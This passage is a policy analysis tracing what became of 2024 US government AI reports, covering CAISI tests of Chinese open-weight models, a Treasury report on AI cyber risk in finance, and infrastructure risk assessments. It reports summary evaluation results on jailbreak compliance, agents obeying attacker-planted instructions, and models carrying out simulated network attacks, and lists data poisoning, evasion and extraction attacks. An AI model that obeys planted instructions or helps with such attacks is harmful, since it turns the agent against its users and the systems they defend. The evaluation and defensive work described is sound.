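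In 2024, NTIA had proposed a system for deciding when open models had become too dangerous. The Action Plan instead asked it to bring interested parties together to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to use open models. This was consistent with NTIA's recommendation to support openness, but the plan left out the indicators, thresholds and planned responses, even though NTIA had justified leaving weights unrestricted partly on the ground that someone would monitor the risks.

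### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The government did some of the measurement NTIA had asked for, but for a different reason. The Action Plan directed CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to evaluate leading Chinese models. Most of these have open weights, so CAISI's evaluations became the government's best public record of what open models can do.

It began with DeepSeek, whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention in January 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published that September, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

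DeepSeek's models did worse on security than the American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) built on that model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". His claim was a political reading of a technical comparison, and later tests were less one-sided.

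CAISI then evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model when it was released but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

#### Turning scores into months

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) published more of its method. It used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine were not public, which made it less likely that the models had seen the answers in training. CAISI chose the benchmarks before it saw the results.

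To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed from item response theory, a statistical method for comparing students who have taken different exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is then

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has a 50% chance of completing it. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit the record of successes and failures, and gives the five areas equal weight.

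It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI put the lag between DeepSeek's V4 Pro and American models at eight months, because the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own figures showed V4 Pro matching American models that were only two months old.

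Much of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. On one mathematics benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved all of them, so the test was too easy to show much difference between them. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

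#### Hacking ability and safeguards

In June 2026 another Beijing company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking ability. That implies a lag of about six months in overall ability and four months in hacking.

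GLM-5.2 also did better on security than earlier Chinese models. Testers tried 31 publicly known attacks for hijacking agents, and none worked. The model refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software without stating such a purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models did.

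CAISI warned that these results show only how easily someone can misuse the model by typing requests. Anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own computer can remove its refusals, as NTIA had explained in 2024. A good refusal score is therefore reassuring about people who use the developer's service, but it is little evidence of safety against a determined attacker who has the weights.

The most worrying result came in July, when CAISI and the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the results.

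| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 attempts |
| Best American closed models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 attempts for the two strongest |

Kimi K3 was well behind the American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. But UK AISI and CAISI concluded from a single complete attack that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, once someone had given it access. They noted that a real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker.

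NTIA had designed its early warning for a situation close to this one. Four closed models had completed the attack before Kimi K3 did, so testers had a signal that open models might follow. But restricting American releases would have made no difference, because Moonshot is a Chinese company. Of the responses NTIA had listed, the useful one was to strengthen the systems that such a model might attack.

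### Was the monitoring programme built?

There is no public evidence that the government ever built NTIA's programme. CAISI collects some of the evidence and measures something very similar to the policymaking runway, but it presents the gap as a measure of American leadership over China and has not published thresholds at which the government would act.

By November 2026 the centre had a new name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include testing for risks in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, studying the use of foreign systems, and checking those systems for hidden malicious behaviour. None concerns thresholds or planned responses for open-weight models. Other agencies could be doing such work in secret, since CAISI leads only the unclassified evaluations, but a secret threshold would give developers no warning.

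Similarly, a November 2026 report on Chinese AI from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that American businesses were already using Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use was hard to track. NTIA had listed adoption as something to monitor, but more than two years later Congress was being told that the government needed to find out which models were in use.

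NTIA's advice on testing before release fared no better. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that in August 2026 the White House was preparing a voluntary review of advanced models that would exempt lower-cost open ones. NTIA had not wanted tests for every open model, so exempting weaker ones would fit its advice. But it had wanted the government to choose which models to test by how dangerous they might be, and a model's price is a poor guide to its danger.

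| NTIA's advice in 2024 | Label | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leave open weights unrestricted for now | Restated | The Action Plan leaves releases to developers |
| Support openness and research computing | Restated | The Action Plan encourages both |
| Measure the gap between open and closed models | Restated in part | CAISI measures how far Chinese models trail American ones |
| Set indicators, thresholds and responses for each risk | Lapsed | No public sign of them |
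| Test some powerful models before their weights become public | Lapsed | No such rule; the White House planned an exemption for lower-cost open models |

### The gap in late 2026

Estimates from the second half of 2026 put the best open-weight models between four and seven months behind the best closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability closed models had six to seven months earlier. In September, a study by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put Chinese open models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

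| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Chinese open models against leading American ones | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, late 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

These estimates do not establish a trend, because they use different tests and two of them cover only hacking. They suggest that open models now catch up with closed ones sooner than most commenters expected in 2024, and in less than the nine months NTIA needed to write its report. A government that started on a response only when a closed model revealed a new danger would probably finish too late.

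The figures mostly cover publicly available models. Officials who test a closed model before release gain some extra time, which is one argument for testing early.

### Proposals to restrict open weights

By early December 2026, the United States had no general restriction on releasing open weights, but the idea was being debated again. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other technology companies urged policymakers to avoid broad restrictions (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Meta has released many of its own, so both have a commercial interest in the outcome, but NTIA had reached a similar conclusion without that interest.

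That September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That power matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the government can block a model after its release only if the developer still controls it. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) reported that another bill would instead promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

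Export controls are another option, which NTIA named in 2024 as a possible legal basis for restrictions. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still help, but only if officials apply them at the right points, since a developer loses control once the weights are public. American law can't regulate the release of Chinese models, but it can regulate earlier steps, such as the supply of chips for training, and some later ones, such as use by American companies.

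The competitive argument has also changed. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. The House Committee on Homeland Security report compares this to the way small American phone companies kept buying Huawei's inexpensive equipment after Congress had warned against it. The investigators found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance, and that much of China's apparent progress depended on abilities extracted from American models.

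They grouped their recommendations under five headings: build an American alternative, know what is running, share information about threats and strengthen defences, punish illicit extraction, and set lasting rules with allies. The first resembles the promotion of openness that NTIA had considered, and the second resembles the monitoring it had recommended. None of the headings refers to limits on what American developers may release.

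## The Treasury report on AI and cybersecurity in finance

Treasury's advice on AI in finance relied mostly on committees through which banks and their regulators already worked together, whereas NTIA's advice depended on a monitoring programme that the government would have had to build from nothing. The committees finished much of the work Treasury had recommended in early 2026, a year after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

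Biden had asked Treasury for a public report on how financial institutions should manage "AI-specific cybersecurity risks". U.S. Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) was that report. The department's office for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure led the work, according to its announcement of 27 March, U.S. Treasury's *U.S. Department of the Treasury Releases Report* (2024). The report covers fraud as well as hacking, because criminals increasingly commit fraud through gaps in security and banks had long used AI to catch it. It leaves out consumer protection, discrimination, financial stability and whether the rules for banks had gaps.

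### Forty-two interviews

Treasury staff held 42 in-depth discussions in late 2023 with financial firms of all sizes, trade associations, consultants, and companies that sell security, payment and AI services. They had help from the Cloud Executive Steering Group, a partnership that Treasury had launched that May after a study of cloud computing in finance, and from the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), an industry-led nonprofit in which trade associations and the most important firms coordinate on security. The FSSCC also held its own expert discussions that autumn and invited Treasury to join them. Its white paper, published in February 2024, is an annex to the Treasury report.

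Treasury lists 42 outside participants, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Nvidia. Four community banks and a credit union represent the smallest institutions. Two of the participants are government bodies, NIST and Treasury's own Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and none is a consumer organization.

Treasury cautioned that its report recorded participants' perceptions and was not an "authoritative assessment of actual AI usage or terminology". That caution is right, but the interviews are still good evidence of what firms do and what worries them. They also show directly that finance lacked a common vocabulary, because participants could not agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant. One firm preferred "augmented intelligence", to stress that people still make the decisions.

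The interviews are less useful for judging how common anything is, because the participants were not a random sample. They are least reliable when participants had something to gain. Security vendors, for example, profit if banks believe that only AI can stop AI-enabled attacks. Every participant told Treasury that current regulation allowed prudent innovation, but the FSSCC complained in its own white paper that regulatory uncertainty could slow new tools even when effective controls existed. Banks may be less critical of regulation when a government department is asking.

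Treasury also cited outside figures, but these measured fraud in general, not AI's share of it. In one survey for Deduce, a company with an interest in identity fraud, 87% of the lenders surveyed had given credit to "synthetic" customers, fake identities that fraudsters assemble from several real people's details. The researchers could not tie the growth of this fraud to AI.

### Why attackers would gain first

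Treasury thought it likely that criminals using new AI tools would have the advantage "at least initially", because they would outpace and outnumber their targets. With these tools, less skilled criminals could write simple but effective attacks, and skilled ones could work faster. Slightly altered malware often gets past software that looks for known patterns. Criminals could also look for a way in with the same AI tools that defenders use to find weaknesses in their own networks.

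Faster attacks can leave a bank exposed even if its own security is no worse than before. For example, suppose a bank needs 20 days to patch a newly discovered flaw and criminals need 30 days to write a working attack, so the bank is safe. If AI cuts the criminals' time to five days, the bank is exposed for 15 days.

Many of the experts also believed that banks could manage most AI-related risks as they manage other IT risks. The two judgments are compatible, since attackers may use familiar methods even if they attack faster. Treasury advised banks to strengthen their ordinary security, use more AI in their defences and share more information about threats. It did not estimate how long "initially" would last, which makes the forecast hard to test.

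The financial firms reported that most successful attacks using AI by early 2024 had involved deception, and they named impersonation as a chief concern. In an early case, fraudsters used a synthetic copy of a chief executive's voice to get nearly $250,000 from a British subsidiary. In 2024, others posed as a company's chief financial officer and tricked an employee in Hong Kong into transferring $25 million. Treasury concluded that even a live video call with a known client might no longer prove the client's identity.

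### Attacks through data, and through vendors

An ordinary program follows code that somebody wrote. What an AI model does depends largely on its training data, so an attacker who can reach the data may not need to touch the code. Treasury described four ways to attack a model:

- In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data or the model's weights. A fraudster might, for example, try to teach a bank's model that a suspicious pattern of payments is normal.
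- In data leakage, the attacker questions a finished model repeatedly until it reveals confidential information from its training.
- In evasion, the attacker leaves the training alone and writes an input that makes the model give the wrong answer.
- In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build a working copy of the model.

Banks already protected live customer data, but some had treated training and test data as low risk. Treasury advised them to give that data the same protection.

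The problem is harder when the data belong to someone else. Treasury expected AI to make banks more dependent on outside suppliers, because few firms have the data, computing power and specialists to build their own systems. Many of the institutions used at least some AI from vendors, and many of those vendors used vendors of their own. A bank can therefore end up relying on a model from a company it has never dealt with, trained on data it has never seen. It remains legally responsible for the result even when it outsources the work.

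### The 50% cut in fraud

The largest firms could build AI systems that small ones could not. One large firm had about 400 employees working on AI to prevent fraud. Small institutions told Treasury they lacked the staff and data to build such systems, and some had trouble getting their own data from their core providers, the companies that run a bank's basic systems for deposits, loans and payments.

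Data matter because a fraud model learns from past cases. If fraud hit one customer in a thousand each year, a bank with 20 million customers would see 20,000 cases, and a bank with 20,000 customers would see 20. A model can find patterns in 20,000 cases that it could not find in 20, however good the small bank's programmers are.

One large firm told Treasury that models trained entirely on its own historical data had reduced fraud by an estimated 50%. Treasury thought fraudsters stopped by such models would probably move to smaller institutions with weaker defences. Even a small shift could hurt those institutions. If the invented big bank stopped half of its 20,000 frauds, and a tenth of those moved to 50 small banks, each small bank would have 20 more cases a year, which would double its fraud.

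The 50% figure is one unnamed firm's estimate of its own success, and Treasury had no data on where the blocked fraud went. If some of it moved to other firms, the financial system as a whole gained less than the firm did. Several interviewees also worried that small banks that could not keep up would merge into large ones.

The obvious remedy is for banks to pool their fraud data. Banks had shared information on cyberattacks since 1999 through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, but they shared little about fraud. Two trade groups, the American Bankers Association (ABA) and the Bank Policy Institute, were trying to change this. Pooling has drawbacks, because transaction histories are private and past fraud cases may over-represent some groups, which a model would then learn to suspect. Large banks also have less to gain from pooling than small ones, although most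 of the institutions interviewed said they wanted better collaboration.

### The advice to banks

One chapter covers the best practices that Biden had asked for. Treasury advised banks to fit AI into their existing risk management, with three lines of defence: the business unit that uses a system, a separate risk department, and internal auditors. It also advised them to ask vendors to tell them when a product starts using AI or changes how it does so, and to describe any models from other companies inside it. It said banks should move customers from login codes sent by text message to hardware keys or passkeys, and avoid generative AI where they must be able to explain a decision.

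Most of these practices came from the interviewees, and Treasury did not test whether they reduced losses. "Common practice among firms that take the subject seriously" would have been more accurate than "best practice", but it is still useful for a small bank to know what those firms do.

### Ten next steps

The report ends with ten subjects for further work. Treasury proposed to work on several of them with the FSSCC and its government counterpart, the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC), through which financial regulators coordinate.

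1. A common AI lexicon. Treasury would develop shared definitions with the two committees, starting from a glossary in its report.
2. The capability gap. It would bring core providers and FSSCC members together, and look for ways to extend small institutions' access to AI through trade associations.
3. The fraud data divide. It would share more of its own fraud data and set up an internal "anti-fraud surge team". Government fraud reports might also feed a common pool for training models.
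4. Regulation. It would map the existing and expected rules on AI in cybersecurity and fraud, and might recommend groups to coordinate regulators.
5. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework. It would help the AI Safety Institute set up a working group to write a version for finance.
6. Data supply chains. It would look into best practices for tracing data, and into "nutrition labels" that state what data a vendor trained a model on, where the data came from, and what happens to anything a customer submits.
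7. Explainability, meaning a system's ability to give reasons for its output. It would study the problem with NIST and research programmes.
8. Skills. Banks needed guidance for less skilled users and AI training for staff such as lawyers and compliance officers.
9. Digital identity. It would monitor new ways of proving identity online, such as mobile driving licences, and support government work on standards.
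10. International coordination. It would keep working with foreign counterparts, including through the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which it chairs jointly with the Bank of England.

Most of these are promises to meet, study or monitor, and Treasury set itself no deadlines. It gave itself no task on skills. The work on the lexicon and the finance version of the NIST framework would be easier to check later because each would produce a document.

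### Two follow-ups before the work changed hands

In December 2024 the U.S. Treasury published *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, which drew on 103 public comment letters. A different part of the department, the Office of Financial Institutions, led the work. The report covered much of what the March report had left out, including privacy and bias. Its findings on small firms' limited resources and dependence on vendors agreed with the interviews. This lends the interviews some support, although some of the same firms and associations may have supplied both sets of evidence. Treasury described the new report in its press release as building on the March one.

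Treasury's *Financial Services Sector Risk Management Plan*, issued in January 2025, was less prominent but turned out to matter more. It is a general plan for threats to the financial system, from natural disasters to quantum computing, and its legal basis was a national security memorandum on critical infrastructure, not the 2023 AI order. Treasury said in the plan that it, the FBIIC and the FSSCC had "launched workstreams to address the challenges identified in the report" of March 2024. It expected them to produce resources to help financial institutions with the operational, security and fraud risks of AI.

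### The six resources of 2026

Treasury announced those resources, or very similar ones, 13 months later. In U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI*, Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, presented six documents for release during February 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Executive Oversight Group, a partnership of the FBIIC and the FSSCC, produced them. The first two appeared on 19 February, and the FSSCC had released the other four by 26 March, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSSCC releases additional AI resources for financial institutions* (2026).

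The AI Lexicon defines AI terms for banks, regulators and vendors. Its definitions come from technical standards, academic literature and government publications, and it is meant to be updated as the technology changes, according to JD Supra's *U.S. Treasury Releases AI Risk Management Tools for Financial Institutions*.

The second document, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, adapts the NIST framework, which many of the banks interviewed in 2024 already used. NIST's version is deliberately general and has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). The finance version keeps that structure and adds 230 control objectives. Each describes a result that a safeguard should achieve and lets the bank choose how. According to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, the Cyber Risk Institute, a nonprofit that writes security standards for finance, was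 a co-author. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes the partnership as saying that more than 100 financial institutions took part.

A bank using the framework first fills out a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. Its answers place it at an adoption stage, and a matrix lists the control objectives for that stage. A bank that is only experimenting with AI has fewer objectives to meet than one that relies on AI to run its business. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes this scaling as a way for institutions of all sizes to use the framework. A guidebook and a reference guide explain the rest of the framework.

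Neither document is binding, but the law firm ZwillGen expects examiners, auditors and lawyers negotiating vendor contracts to refer to them even if no regulator formally adopts them (ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026)). This could help small banks make demands of large vendors, because they could point to an agreed list. Examiners could also start asking banks about the list, even though it is voluntary.

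The other four resources cover identity, explainability, data labels and fraud. More than 130 experts contributed to the identity papers, according to Biometric Update's *Better Identity Coalition partners on gen AI fraud threat mitigation guidance*. The papers describe ten tactics for attacking login and identity checks, and a companion paper calls for government action in four areas, including better ways to verify people remotely, as CFOtech reported.

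| Next step in March 2024 | Resource in 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Common AI lexicon | AI Lexicon | Close |
| Capability gap | Framework scaled to each bank's stage of adoption | Partial: guidance, but no staff or tools |
| Fraud data divide | Paper on AI-enhanced fraud | Partial: advice on deepfakes, training and incident response, but no shared data |
| Mapping of regulation | None | None |
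| Finance version of the NIST framework | Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework | Close |
| Data supply chains and nutrition labels | Data Nutrition Labeling | Close |
| Explainability | *AI and Explainability in Finance* | Close |
| Skills | Advice on fraud education in the fraud paper | Partial |
| Digital identity | Two papers on AI attacks against identity and authentication | Close, and more ambitious than Treasury's promise to monitor |
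| International coordination | None of the six; the G7 group issued a statement on AI in 2025 | Separate work |

Each of the six resources addresses a subject from the 2024 list. They match the list least well on fraud data, the problem behind the story of the 50% cut. A small bank now has a guide to deepfakes and a list of controls, but neither provides the thousands of past fraud cases the bank would need to train a good model.

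### Descent or coincidence?

In both February press releases, Trump's officials presented the work as support for the AI Action Plan and did not mention the March 2024 report. In the second, U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, the department's Chief AI Officer, Paras Malik, said the aim was to help institutions "move faster with AI". Nextgov's *New Treasury initiative targets improved cyber risk management for AI tools* (2026) likewise described the resources as part of the administration's drive to reduce regulatory friction. Treasury had emphasized caution more in 2024.

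The origin of the six resources is hard to trace. The ABA Banking Journal describes all of them without mentioning the earlier report. KPMG's published selection of the framework's main references includes the European Union's AI Act, an international standard on AI management and American guidance on model risk, but not the Treasury report, though the full framework may still cite it.

The dates are much better evidence. Six months before the Action Plan came out, Treasury had recorded that it and the two committees had started their workstreams because of the March 2024 report. The Action Plan may explain why officials finished the work and how they presented it, but it cannot explain why they began it.

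The FBIIC and the FSSCC took part in both the 2024 report and the 2026 resources. Treasury's official for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, whose office had led the report, spoke for Treasury about the resources. In its first February announcement, Treasury wrote of tools to "manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks", a phrase from Biden's 2023 order.

The labels are the clearest link between the Treasury report and the later work. The bank PNC was one of the 42 participants in 2024. That April, a month after the report came out, PNC's conference slides, *Governance Around AI* (2024), listed "nutrition labels" among Treasury's best practices. The slides also name a PNC executive, Debbie Guild, as the FSSCC's chair. In 2026 PNC co-wrote the Data Nutrition Labeling paper, and its chief executive, William Demchak, sat on the oversight group. A group that started afresh in 2025 might well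 have decided to write a glossary, but it is much less likely to have chosen the same food metaphor with the same bank involved.

Treasury's January 2025 plan refers to workstreams, while its 2026 announcement refers to an oversight group. The two appear to be the same project, though this is an inference from their having the same committees, subjects and promised products. That overlap seems enough to treat the 2026 work as a continuation of the earlier work.

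The FSSCC had already suggested a "sector-specific profile" of the NIST framework in its white paper of February 2024, so Treasury was adopting an idea from the industry it was interviewing. But the FSSCC had organized its discussions to inform the report that Biden had ordered. The order gave banks and officials an opportunity to agree on a list of tasks, and the committees responsible for the list remained after the order was revoked.

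The five close matches in the table can therefore be labelled *continued*, since the committees completed projects that Treasury had begun, even if Treasury officials no longer mention the projects' origin. The mapping of regulation appears to have *lapsed*. The advice on fraud continued only in part, without the data.

### AI-driven attacks since 2025

In a statement agreed in September 2025, the G7 Cyber Expert Group took up the international step and encouraged governments to monitor generative and agentic AI, work with companies and academics, and deal with new cyber risks early (G7 Cyber Expert Group, 2025). Treasury had promised much the same things 18 months before.

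Treasury's meetings in 2026 were mostly about AI adoption. On 4 March, its AI Innovation Series brought together banks, insurers, technology firms and regulators to discuss strategy and governance, and Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Paul Atkins gave a keynote (U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026)). The second roundtable, on 7 April, was about "value generation and efficiency", according to a second U.S. Treasury *READOUT* (2026).

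The threat forecast in 2024 later materialized. In September 2026, Jeffery Yong of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, called the most advanced models a "game changer" for cyberattacks (Yong 2026, *When machines attack*). Yong wrote that these models can find critical flaws, write working attacks and carry out multi-step operations by themselves. They reduce the skill, time and money that a sophisticated attack requires, as Treasury's interviewees had described, but they also help defenders find flaws and respond faster. Yong's account supports the claim that attackers have gained a great deal, but it leaves open whether they have gained more than the banks.

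In 2024, many participants expected AI to affect only less sophisticated malware at first. That may have been true for a while, but by 2026 AI models could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish.

The biggest change is that cyber risk from AI is now being treated as a problem for the whole financial system. Treasury's 2024 advice was for individual institutions and set financial stability aside. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, told the G20's finance ministers and central bankers that cyber risk from advanced AI was its "most immediate concern". Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported that Bailey urged firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once or affects technology they all share. A bank can follow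 all the advice in the March 2024 report and still be disrupted when a widely used supplier fails. The report's interviewees had seen the growing dependence on vendors, but mainly as a matter of each bank knowing what it was buying.

American bank regulators have responded unevenly. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in September that bank boards and managers should take an active part in preventing cyber incidents, and that supervision should be tailored to a bank's size and complexity (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). Tailoring spares small banks work designed for global ones. But if fraud moves towards the weakest institutions, small banks need more protection than their size suggests, and lighter supervision will not provide it.

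That same month, Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that the federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. State attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction. The agencies' choice is hard to reconcile with Treasury's 2024 assurance to banks that existing risk management principles would cover AI as they cover any other technology. A bank that uses an AI agent still has the same legal duties, but less guidance on what they require.

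By October, banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The federal agencies had also proposed two new guidance documents on the risks of relying on outside suppliers, the subject where the 2024 interviews and Bailey's letter overlap most clearly. In November, the agencies extended the comment periods by a month after the ABA and other groups asked for more time.

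## The yearly risk assessments of critical infrastructure

Finance is one of 16 sectors that the US government classes as critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that losing them would badly damage security, the economy or public health. The others include energy, water, transport, health care, communications and dams. Biden's order called for an assessment of AI risks in every sector at least once a year, while the other eight reporting tasks did not recur.

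### From assessments to binding rules

Section 4.3 of the 2023 order, as printed in the Federal Register, set out a sequence:

1. Within 90 days, and at least yearly after that, agencies responsible for a sector would assess its AI risks and ways to reduce them. They would work with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that coordinates infrastructure protection, and send the results to the Secretary of Homeland Security.
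2. Within 180 days, the secretary would build NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into safety guidelines for the companies and public bodies that own and run infrastructure.
3. Within 240 days of completing the guidelines, the national security adviser and the budget director would coordinate agencies' steps to make them mandatory, in whole or in part.

CISA's role was to look for risks that cross sectors. A water company needs electricity and a power company needs telecommunications, so an AI failure in one sector can disrupt others.

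Biden could order agencies to work towards mandatory rules, but they could impose only rules that Congress had authorized. He could only encourage independent regulators, such as those for nuclear plants and interstate electricity transmission, to consider doing the same. Even if every agency had cooperated, the rules would probably have covered some sectors much better than others.

### What the first round found

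GAO, the congressional auditor, obtained all the assessments and reported on them in December 2024. Nine agencies had submitted 17, one for each sector and one for a subsector, apparently election infrastructure. This confirmed the White House's claim, which Stanford HAI had been unable to check. Homeland Security received the assessments and also wrote some of them, because it leads or jointly leads several sectors.

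GAO did not reveal which agency had written what, because the contents were sensitive. The public therefore knows about the first round mostly from GAO's totals and the general findings that Homeland Security published.

The agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, such as forecasting, detecting faults and guarding sites. Operators had mainly adopted AI for tasks they had already partly automated, and the agencies expected more complex uses later. The agencies consistently thought attackers could use AI to expand and improve their existing methods. The Energy Department was the most open about its own sector. According to Dark Reading's *Feds*, the department listed ten promising uses and four kinds of risk: unintentional failures, attacks on AI systems, hostile uses of AI, and tampering with the AI supply chain.

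### The April 2024 guidelines

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its guidelines on 29 April 2024, the day it announced the CBRN report. According to DHS (2024), CISA led the writing and drew on its own analysis of the 17 assessments, so the first step of Biden's sequence informed the second.

The guidelines divide the risks into three categories, which the law firm Hogan Lovells summarized in *Security Snippets*:

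- Attacks using AI include automated physical attacks, malware that operates by itself, and deception of staff.
- Attacks on AI systems include data poisoning, evasion and model extraction, which Treasury had also described to banks, and attacks that interrupt a system's service.
- Failures in design and implementation need no attacker. Operators may trust a model too much or too little, maintain it badly, or find that it breaks down in unfamiliar conditions.

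The advice follows the four functions of NIST's framework: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a water company uses an AI model to set its chlorine dose. Managers would *govern* the risk by making someone responsible for the model and giving safety priority over savings. They would *map* it by listing every place where the company uses AI, including in suppliers' products, and what could go wrong in each. Staff would *measure* it by checking the model's doses against laboratory readings and tracking the errors. They might *manage* it by capping the dose the model can set and keeping a manual control ready.

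Malcolm Harkins of HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security, told Dark Reading that these were "great chapters" but that success would depend on how thoroughly each company carried them out. Phil Tonkin of Dragos, which protects industrial systems, described a danger particular to infrastructure. The most advanced models run in the cloud, so a plant that uses one must connect its control equipment to an outside service. An attacker may then get in through that trusted connection. Tonkin advised operators to send as little data as possible and monitor traffic in both directions.

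### What GAO found missing

GAO's auditors took six basic activities from federal guidance on risk assessment and checked their choice with experts, including some at Homeland Security. They then compared the 17 assessments with the list and found that none fully covered all six activities.

| Activity | Assessments that covered it fully | The others |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 in part |
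| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks, including likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 in part, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None combined likelihood with impact |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 | 7 in part, 10 not at all |

The agencies listed risks well but did not rank them. Only one assessment estimated how likely the risks were, and without that estimate it is hard to decide where to spend money first. For example, suppose a power company has a 0.1% chance each year of losing $100 million because an AI model that helps balance the grid fails, and a 50% chance of losing $2 million to a fraud using a cloned voice. The average yearly loss is $100,000 from the grid failure and $1 million from the fraud. A manager who knew only the size of each loss would rank the grid failure first.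 That might still be the right choice, since a blackout harms people outside the company, but the manager needs to know both the size and the likelihood of each loss to decide sensibly.

The assessments did not always match risks with specific remedies. One agency described risks from using AI to run networks and wrote that several strategies existed to keep networks reliable, but did not name them. Others gave useful specifics, such as "kill switches" for a compromised AI system.

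Agencies told GAO that 90 days had been too short and that they lacked data on how their sectors used AI. A simpler cause of the gaps in their assessments was the Homeland Security template that most of them had followed. It did not cover likelihood, the level of risk, or which remedies matched which risks, the three things the assessments mostly lacked.

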